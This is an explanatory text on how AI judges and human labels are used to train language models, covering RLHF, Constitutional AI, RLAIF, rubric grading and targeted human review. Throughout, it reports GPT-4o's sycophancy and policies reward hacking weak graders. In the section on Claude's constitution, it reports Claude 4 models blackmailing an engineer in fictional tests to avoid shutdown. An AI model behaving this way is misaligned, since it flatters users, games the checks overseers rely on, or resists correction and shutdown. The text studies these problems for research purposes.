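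OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of users, and added more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

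Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 4 and 9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, even though the primary signal is just as accurate as before. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or separate tests of each change, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

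The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still came from people, but users who rate an answer just after reading it judge how it feels at that moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

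The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval the model had been trained to win. The testers' impressions were vague but independent of the reward.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

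### Who buys human data in 2026

Spending on human data is growing. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that build large general-purpose models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to its workers, or roughly $400 million in six months.

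The work of giving feedback has moved towards experts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters are offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who do this work, explains the change. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work.

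On one Mercor project in the feature, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a list of what made it ideal. So there is still demand for human-written answers from specialists, even though Meta had stopped collecting human-written answers for Llama 2. Ordinary judging also continues, and one worker from that project moved to another where she assessed chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the model followed instructions.

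Higher spending may reflect higher pay rather than more comparisons. A million dollars buys about 22,000 hours of work at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one advertisement for copywriters, but only 2,500 hours at $400.

Buyers are also becoming more selective. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese market, describes model developers who measure what a dataset adds to training and blacklist suppliers of disorganised data. Demand there has shifted from labels to tasks, simulated working environments and programs that check the results. Mercor is preparing for the same shift, and announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments. Some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks.

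## Replacing human judges with AI judges

A developer who can't afford enough human comparisons can get them from another language model and leave the rest of the RLHF loop unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe this as using the probability that a model prefers an answer in place of the probability that a person does. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training magnifies the difference.

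### Constitutional AI

Anthropic gave the first large demonstration in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The company trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm, using 16 principles its researchers wrote instead. Under one principle, the AI judge chooses the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

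They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and had it correct its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the job.
2. The developers ask it to criticise this answer according to a randomly drawn principle. It notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
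3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, and it now advises against hacking.
4. Criticism and rewriting continue with newly drawn principles, for four rounds in all.
5. The developers train a language model that has had no RLHF on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues still kept them because they make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

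The AI judge comes in at the next stage. The newly trained model writes two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts, and another language model uses one of the principles to judge which is better. The developers record the probability it gives to each answer, so a label might be 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. They train a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then use the reward model to train the policy.

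The AI judge replaced people only for the harmlessness comparisons, which made up 57 per cent of the total. People still supplied every helpfulness label and wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

Before replacing human judges with a model, the team tested the model's judgment on 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. Language models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that larger language models would match them. The test measured the right thing, the judge's accuracy rather than the policy's skill, but only on pairs that the developers had thought of.

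Crowdworkers then found the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, without a great loss in helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the older assistant had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. But the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels had tended to reward evasive replies, while those who tested the finished assistants were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question. Human labels collected under the newer instructions might also have produced a better assistant, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using AI judges.

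After too much training, the new assistant also hacked its reward. It became overly harsh or ended its replies to most provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels, had recommended therapy in a similarly formulaic way.

Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the principles to discourage overreaction. They also limited the judge's probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because a judge that reasons before it answers tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.98 pushes the scores of two answers 3.9 points apart, while a label of 0.6 pushes them only 0.4 points apart. Training on the limited labels therefore pushes the reward model less toward extreme scores, and the policy gains less reward from extreme answers.

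### AI and human labels on the same answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI feedback, which Constitutional AI had not done. The Google researchers had a large model, PaLM 2 L, judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators judged the trained models' answers.

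| Human evaluators' verdict | AI feedback | Human feedback | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the human-feedback model's 50 per cent of the time and its helpful replies 52 per cent of the time, so neither kind of feedback had a clear advantage. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

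The reward models trained on AI labels did this well even though they were worse at predicting human choices. They matched people on 74.2 per cent of summary pairs, compared with 79.3 per cent for the reward model trained on human labels. On helpfulness pairs, the figures were 67.8 and 76.0 per cent. On harmlessness, the AI-trained reward model was also slightly less accurate, yet it produced the better policy. A developer who waited for the AI-trained reward model to predict human choices as well as the human-trained one would have kept paying for human labels in all three tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the policy.

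The order of the answers also affects AI judges. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18 per cent of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56 per cent. To correct for this, they asked the judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If a judge always gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, answer A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5. That label gives the reward model no information about which answer is better, but it doesn't bias the model towards either one.

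This may help explain why a poor judge did so well. The smallest PaLM 2 model, which was no bigger than the policy it was training, agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs, compared with 78 per cent for PaLM 2 L. People agree with each other on 73 to 77 per cent, but the researchers tested the models only on pairs where the human judge had been confident, which makes the models look better. Yet a policy trained on the small model's labels beat the starting model 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent with the large judge.

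For helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used exactly the same model as judge and as starting policy. They also dropped the reward model, a method called direct RLAIF. During training, the judge rates every new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the reward is 7.7 before rescaling. People preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting model's 66 per cent of the time. The judge stayed fixed throughout, whereas in methods where a model judges itself over repeated rounds, both the judge and the policy change.

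Direct scoring also worked better than going through a reward model. With the same small judge, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the data it was trained on, while the judge scores each new answer directly. But a fixed judge makes the same mistakes at every step, so the policy has many chances to learn to exploit them.

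### Would copying the judge have worked as well?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from access to a better model rather than from the feedback itself. Developers of open models often trained them first to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from the stronger GPT-4.

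To separate the two, the researchers took about 46,000 prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and trained several base models in three ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's preferences on the rest with DPO
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. For most base models, training on GPT-4's preferences after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitation alone. But imitating GPT-4, with no preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When the initial imitation also used GPT-4's answers, training on its preferences improved the win rate little or not at all.

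Training Mistral 7B with DPO on GPT-4's preferences raised its score by 14.4 points, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it by at most 3.4. Training the model to imitate GPT-4 raised the score by about 20. The researchers suspect PPO did poorly partly because they had little computing power for it.

They explain the pattern with a toy problem in which 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best. The student's answers lie around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. A judge can only pick the better of the answers it sees. If the student never writes an answer near the 80th percentile, it can learn what one looks like by copying the teacher, but not from the judge's choices.

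This is an important check on claims about AI feedback, but it needs a teacher that is better than the student, which the developer of the most capable model doesn't have. It also can't explain Google's result, in which the same model was both the judge and the starting policy. The policy improved even though imitating the judge would have meant imitating itself.

The evaluation may also have favoured imitation. GPT-4 both supplied the answers and evaluated the models, so any bias toward its own style would have helped the models that copied it. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude, but Claude also had both roles in that test. They used one model as critic and evaluator to give AI feedback the best chance of success, and they didn't have people judge the results.

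Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to human feedback. Few people hired to write thousands of answers will write each one in the detail they would like to read, so a model can learn more from their preferences than from their writing. A language model, by contrast, can use less computation to write an answer than to compare two, because comparing them requires reading both.

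### Rubrics

From late 2024, developers increasingly gave the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer. In an example from the RLHF Book, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and lists engaging language as a further criterion.

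The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2, its reward is 8/10. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault.

Experts sometimes write the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. Judging the whole run cost around $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined over the last two. On prompts kept out of training, it rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the developers used those prompts to pick the best of ten versions, so the real gain is probably smaller. In larger projects, a language model usually writes the criteria, following detailed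 human instructions and sometimes a reference answer.

The training report for the open model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes several kinds of judge used together. Programs check code, logic and whether the model followed instructions, while a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended tasks, another model compares each answer with a fixed reference. When the policy writes a research report, a judge marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

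Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such rewards are. At Scale AI, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in each field.

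Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's newly earned rubric credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, as the policy increasingly learned to satisfy the grader instead of the rubric. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

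A separate medical test confirmed that the grader's quality mattered. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader just as much, so using a more competent policy didn't make the weak grader any safer.

The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns which criteria a rubric would include. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking or widened again midway through training. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

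Even an accurate grader can't make up for a poor rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader, while judges who rated the answers without a rubric preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something. If a rubric lists ten facts and doesn't penalise false statements, a policy can add doubtful claims without lowering its score.

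### Teaching the principles directly

Anthropic now also trains Claude on its principles directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgement in particular situations.

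*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers mostly blamed a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary RLHF on conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used software tools. Human feedback on chats had not prepared the model for this, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI.

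Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI judge had confirmed that the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent.

A different set of examples, conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked just as well with much less data. Claude wrote the scenarios, answered them, and rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, much as its predecessor had done in 2022. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

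The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of these texts described the test scenarios, but training on a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In experiments with a smaller model, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These figures cover only a few kinds of fictional scenario. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour on those tests without improving the results of a broader audit, so better figures may not reflect better behaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages this. The rewards would still have to fit the constitution, so a developer still needs accurate judges.

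### From labels to text

People are still involved in training, but their role changes. In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles guided about 11,400 comparisons on average. If the developers reword a principle, the AI judge can relabel those comparisons without further human review. Reading 16 sentences and objecting to one is also much easier than working out what tens of thousands of labels add up to.

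Replacing human judges also changes who has influence. A page of instructions written by a few researchers replaced thousands of judgements by crowdworkers. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles rather casually and thought a wider group should revise them. The current constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, so not all of the text is human input.

Written criteria can leave out part of people's judgement. A person can mark an answer down because it seems wrong, even if she can't say why, as with the testers who thought OpenAI's sycophantic update felt slightly off. A rubric has no criterion for this reaction, while a broad principle, such as asking what a wise person would say, leaves more room for it but makes the result depend on the AI judge's own idea of wisdom.

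People still checked the results. They made about 18,400 comparisons to test the finished models in Constitutional AI, and Google's evaluators supplied about 18,000 ratings.

The RLHF Book describes a similarly uneven change across the industry, where AI has replaced human demonstrations more than human preferences. People still write answers to some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preferences, Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but he expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. Nvidia has trained models on a mixture of both, and some developers send only the difficult comparisons to people. Lambert thinks AI feedback will never replace human data completely, but he notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives companies finer control over their products.

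### Long answers and familiar styles

AI judges, like people, often favour longer answers. In Google's summarisation experiment, the starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, rising to 164 after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback. Lee and colleagues used the evaluators' choices to estimate how often each trained model would have beaten the starting model with summaries of equal length. The win rate fell from 71 to 59 per cent for AI feedback and from 73 to 61 per cent for human feedback. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each model's advantage over an even split.

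This correction shows a developer how much of a gain to believe, but it doesn't stop the policy from writing longer answers. Step 3.5 Flash reports that reducing the reward for excessive length during training was effective. A penalty has to be fairly gentle because some questions need long answers. Rubrics can further encourage length, since a longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric lists.

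AI judges may also favour their own answers over those of other models. The RLHF Book cites research that found this tendency, known as self-preference bias. The bias is hard to measure because a model's answers may in fact be better. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answers to a rival's in 60 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4 prefers its own in 70 per cent. Only the extra ten percentage points suggest bias, and calculating that difference requires human labels on the same pairs.

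In training, such a bias would reward the policy for sounding like the judge, and the policy would then score well on a test with the same judge. A judge from another developer is less likely to share the preference, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues took their panel from three companies. Researchers have also built models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus, but few published training recipes use them. Lambert considers them unnecessary for most tasks because the leading general models already get extensive training as judges.

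Another option is to combine judges before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader that learns to reproduce the median score that several of the most capable models give on each criterion. If three models give 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the grader learns 0.8, so one unusually harsh or generous model has little effect.

### Errors that judges share

Combining judges reduces errors only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10 per cent of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the majority is still wrong on 10 per cent, and their agreement makes the wrong answers look more certain.

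There are signs that judges share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. The types of error included accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related idea in place of the one the criterion asked for. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of both graders' mistakes. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors but may still wrongly credit the same kinds of answers.

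The panel probably has blind spots of its own. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three members rejected it, so the grader's mistake went uncounted if even one member shared it. The panel's agreement with human graders was within the range of agreement among people, so it is a useful but fallible standard.

A judge can also share a blind spot with the policy it grades. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the reward model from Claude's own RLHF training to select training examples for the blackmail tests. It worked even worse than the AI judge, whose selection had left misbehaviour at 15 per cent. They believe that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

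Using another company's model as the judge reduces this risk, but perhaps by less each year. Developers often train models on the answers of stronger ones, so a judge and a policy from different companies may have learned from the same source. Adding more AI judges won't reveal a mistake that they all make, but fresh human labels can, as long as people can still recognise it. Many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

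## Keeping people for the cases the AI judge gets wrong

An AI judge can label most items while people label the rest. The number of mistakes people correct then depends on which items they get. Suppose the judge mislabels 20 of 100 pairs and people have time to relabel ten. They would correct about two mistakes if the ten were picked at random, but five if half of the ten were mislabelled.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested human labelling without targeting it at particular cases. They trained three small open models on human preference data at an estimated $1.30 per example, on AI-generated conversations with AI labels at one to two cents, or on a mixture. For the same money, human data never did better than AI data. It matched AI data only when the researchers spent $13,000 on it, more than ten times the most they spent on AI data, and then only in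 the helpfulness tests. No mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources. But the people and the AI judge labelled different conversations, so the human labels could not correct the judge's mistakes.

### Finding the mislabelled pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft method called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), which directs people to the pairs that the AI judge has probably mislabelled.

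1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and of what makes a good answer.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose.
3. They sort the pairs by this margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the whole dataset. A margin near or below zero marks the label as suspect.
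4. People label a batch of suspect pairs. If a margin is extremely negative, the developers simply reverse the label without asking anyone.
5. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more influence, with the AI labels that have high margins. The developers leave out many doubtful AI labels in early rounds and fewer later.
6. They train a new reward model on this set and repeat the process.

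The reward model learned from GPT-4o's labels, but it can still find GPT-4o's isolated mistakes because they conflict with the other labels. Consistent mistakes are harder to find. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns that rule and gives the wrong labels high margins.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on Anthropic's 161,000 pairs of chat replies and on 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label both datasets in full. With human labels for 6 per cent of the chat pairs, or about 9,700, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7 per cent of the summary pairs, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. The researchers then trained policies on the finished labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies'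 answers with the starting model's.

| Source of the labels | Wins on chat replies | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The method needed human labels. When the researchers ran five rounds without any, starting from a weaker AI judge, accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent on both datasets.

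However, the experiment used no new human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels in the existing datasets, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25 per cent of the chat labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. They used the edited labels both to simulate the annotators' answers and to measure accuracy. These labels are more consistent than real people's, so a reward model can match them more easily. The researchers edited them because human mistakes tend to fall among the same low-margin pairs as the AI's mistakes. In practice, RLTHF would therefore give people many of the pairs they label least reliably, and 6 to 7 per cent is probably a best case.

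### Human labels as examples for the judge

Human labels can also improve the AI judge's work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many with unreliable labels. In eight rounds, people carefully checked a small set of pairs, and the developers looked for the ones their reward model got wrong. They then found similar unchecked pairs and gave them to several AI judges, along with related human-labelled pairs as examples.

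For each pair in the human-checked set, the developers retrieved eight similar pairs if the reward model chose wrongly. If it chose correctly, they retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. That is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. This concentrated the AI labelling where the reward model was weak.

This stage covered about a million pairs. AI judges and reward models then processed the rest without further human labels, and the developers kept 26 million pairs in total. The resulting eight-billion-parameter reward model outperformed all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks.

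Tests of the first round suggest that the early human work mattered. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. In a separate test, human labels added 3.2 points when people had written guidance, search engines and AI tools, but only 0.4 when they saw just the conversation and the two answers. The team lacked the resources to repeat the whole process with fewer human labels, so it is unclear how early people could have stopped.

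### When to trust the judge's confidence

RLTHF flags labels that are probably wrong, while Hybrid Preferences, a 2024 method by Miranda and colleagues, learns which items benefit most from a human label. These aren't always the same items, because another label adds little when people are evenly split on an item.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate such real disagreement from uncertainty that more human labels could reduce. Lail uses a small statistical model to estimate, from the existing human labels, how far to trust the judge on each item. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, and for each pair 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. With extra labels for a tenth of the pairs, targeting the reducible uncertainty removed 83 per cent more error than targeting total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs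 with the fewest labels worked about as well.

Asking the judge how sure it is can send people to the wrong cases. Lail had a model predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no information, and 15 when its predictions were almost perfect.

Asking the same question many times can give a better measure of confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe an AI rater at Google DeepMind that searches the web to check whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the confidence. If the verdict is "accurate" in 30 of 50 valid runs, the confidence is 0.6.

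The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority verdict was right on 71.3 per cent and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdicts for these 280 sentences corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be smaller.

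They also tried nine ways of helping the human raters with these difficult sentences. The best was to show them the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI too often when it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI was 91.3 per cent.

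Part of this last gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, more practised raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to retest such assistance as the raters gain experience.

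### A cutoff with a guarantee

The DeepMind researchers could find a good cutoff because they already knew the correct answer for every sentence, but a developer trying to save labels doesn't have all those answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that a cutoff chosen by hand gives no guarantee about the error rate among the accepted verdicts.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to set the confidence threshold below which people label an item, with a guarantee on the share of wrong labels. The developer first picks the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, ε, and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, α. If both are 5 per cent, a dataset of 10,000 items has at most a one in 20 chance of containing more than 500 wrong labels.

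1. The AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible cutoff, the developer uses the sample to estimate what share of the whole dataset would be wrong if the AI's labels stood for every item up to that cutoff. She then calculates an upper confidence bound on this share.
4. She takes the lowest cutoff at which the bound exceeds ε. Experts label every item at or above it, and the AI's labels stand for the rest.

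With a sample of 1,000 items and a measured error share s, a simple version of the bound is

s + 1.645·√(s(1 − s)/1,000).

The bound is 3.9 per cent if s is 3 per cent, and just over 5 per cent if s is 4 per cent. To stay within a 5 per cent limit, the developer therefore has to stop when the measured error reaches about 4 per cent. A larger sample would let her go closer to the limit.

The procedure can safely try thousands of cutoffs, even though some of the bounds will be too low by chance. The error share can only grow as the cutoff rises, so the procedure fails only if it passes the first cutoff at which the true error exceeds ε. It passes that cutoff only if the bound there is too low, and the probability of this is at most α.

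The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but the method then saves fewer expert labels. Candès and colleagues set ε and α to 5 per cent and tested three tasks, such as classifying the political bias of news articles. GPT-4o alone mislabelled 19 to 38 per cent of items, and the method saved 14 to 28 per cent of the expert labels. A fixed cutoff at 10 per cent stated uncertainty saved more labels but exceeded the error limit in two of the three tasks. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each news article raised the share of labels saved on the political bias task from 14 to 42 per cent.

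The guarantee covers the dataset as a whole and assumes the expert labels are correct. If the AI supplies 2,000 of 10,000 labels, the 500 permitted mistakes could mean that a quarter of the AI's labels are wrong. Other methods, such as Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, guarantee a level of agreement with people on the AI verdicts they accept. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to choosing the best of several answers. The judge first narrows the answers to a shortlist, then picks one or abstains.

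Candès and colleagues also assume that the items are fixed, but a policy's answers change during training. Suppose a developer sets the cutoff using Monday's answers, and by Friday the policy has learned to cite invented sources, which the judge confidently approves. Monday's sample contained no such answers, so the cutoff lets them all through. The guarantee covers only Monday's answers. Reward hacking makes this failure especially likely. The developer needs a new random sample whenever the policy has changed substantially.

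### How much an audit set can show

The size of an audit limits how low an error rate it can establish. Suppose people check 300 random AI labels and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but can't conclude that it is zero. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

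If the judge agrees with people on 80 per cent of 400 pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The 95 per cent range is about twice that in each direction, so the true agreement could be from 76 to 84 per cent. A developer can't tell from 400 pairs whether a judge has slipped from 80 to 78 per cent. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many pairs. Many published checks use fewer than 400. Banerjee and colleagues had two people label 50 pairs per task, and on summaries the two agreed with each other 60 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty of about 14 points in each direction.

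Random checks usually miss rare but serious errors. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice that the judge approves, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, though a million answers would contain about 100. The agreement rate also counts such a mistake the same as a dispute over two nearly equal summaries. Developers therefore have to search for serious errors deliberately, for example with prompts designed to provoke them.

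Agreement also hides mistakes that people and the judge share. Suppose they agree on 320 of 400 pairs, but in 40 of these both wrongly choose the more polished answer, so both are right on only 280. In each of the 80 disagreements, one of them is right, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. A larger audit set would not solve this problem, which is worst when the task is too hard for the people checking.

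### Mistakes that users notice

Someone who uses an answer may discover a fault that a judge would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted four kinds of mistake in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, producing 2,000 flawed answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users deletes all of them. A model then tried to improve each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix the mistake and once without.

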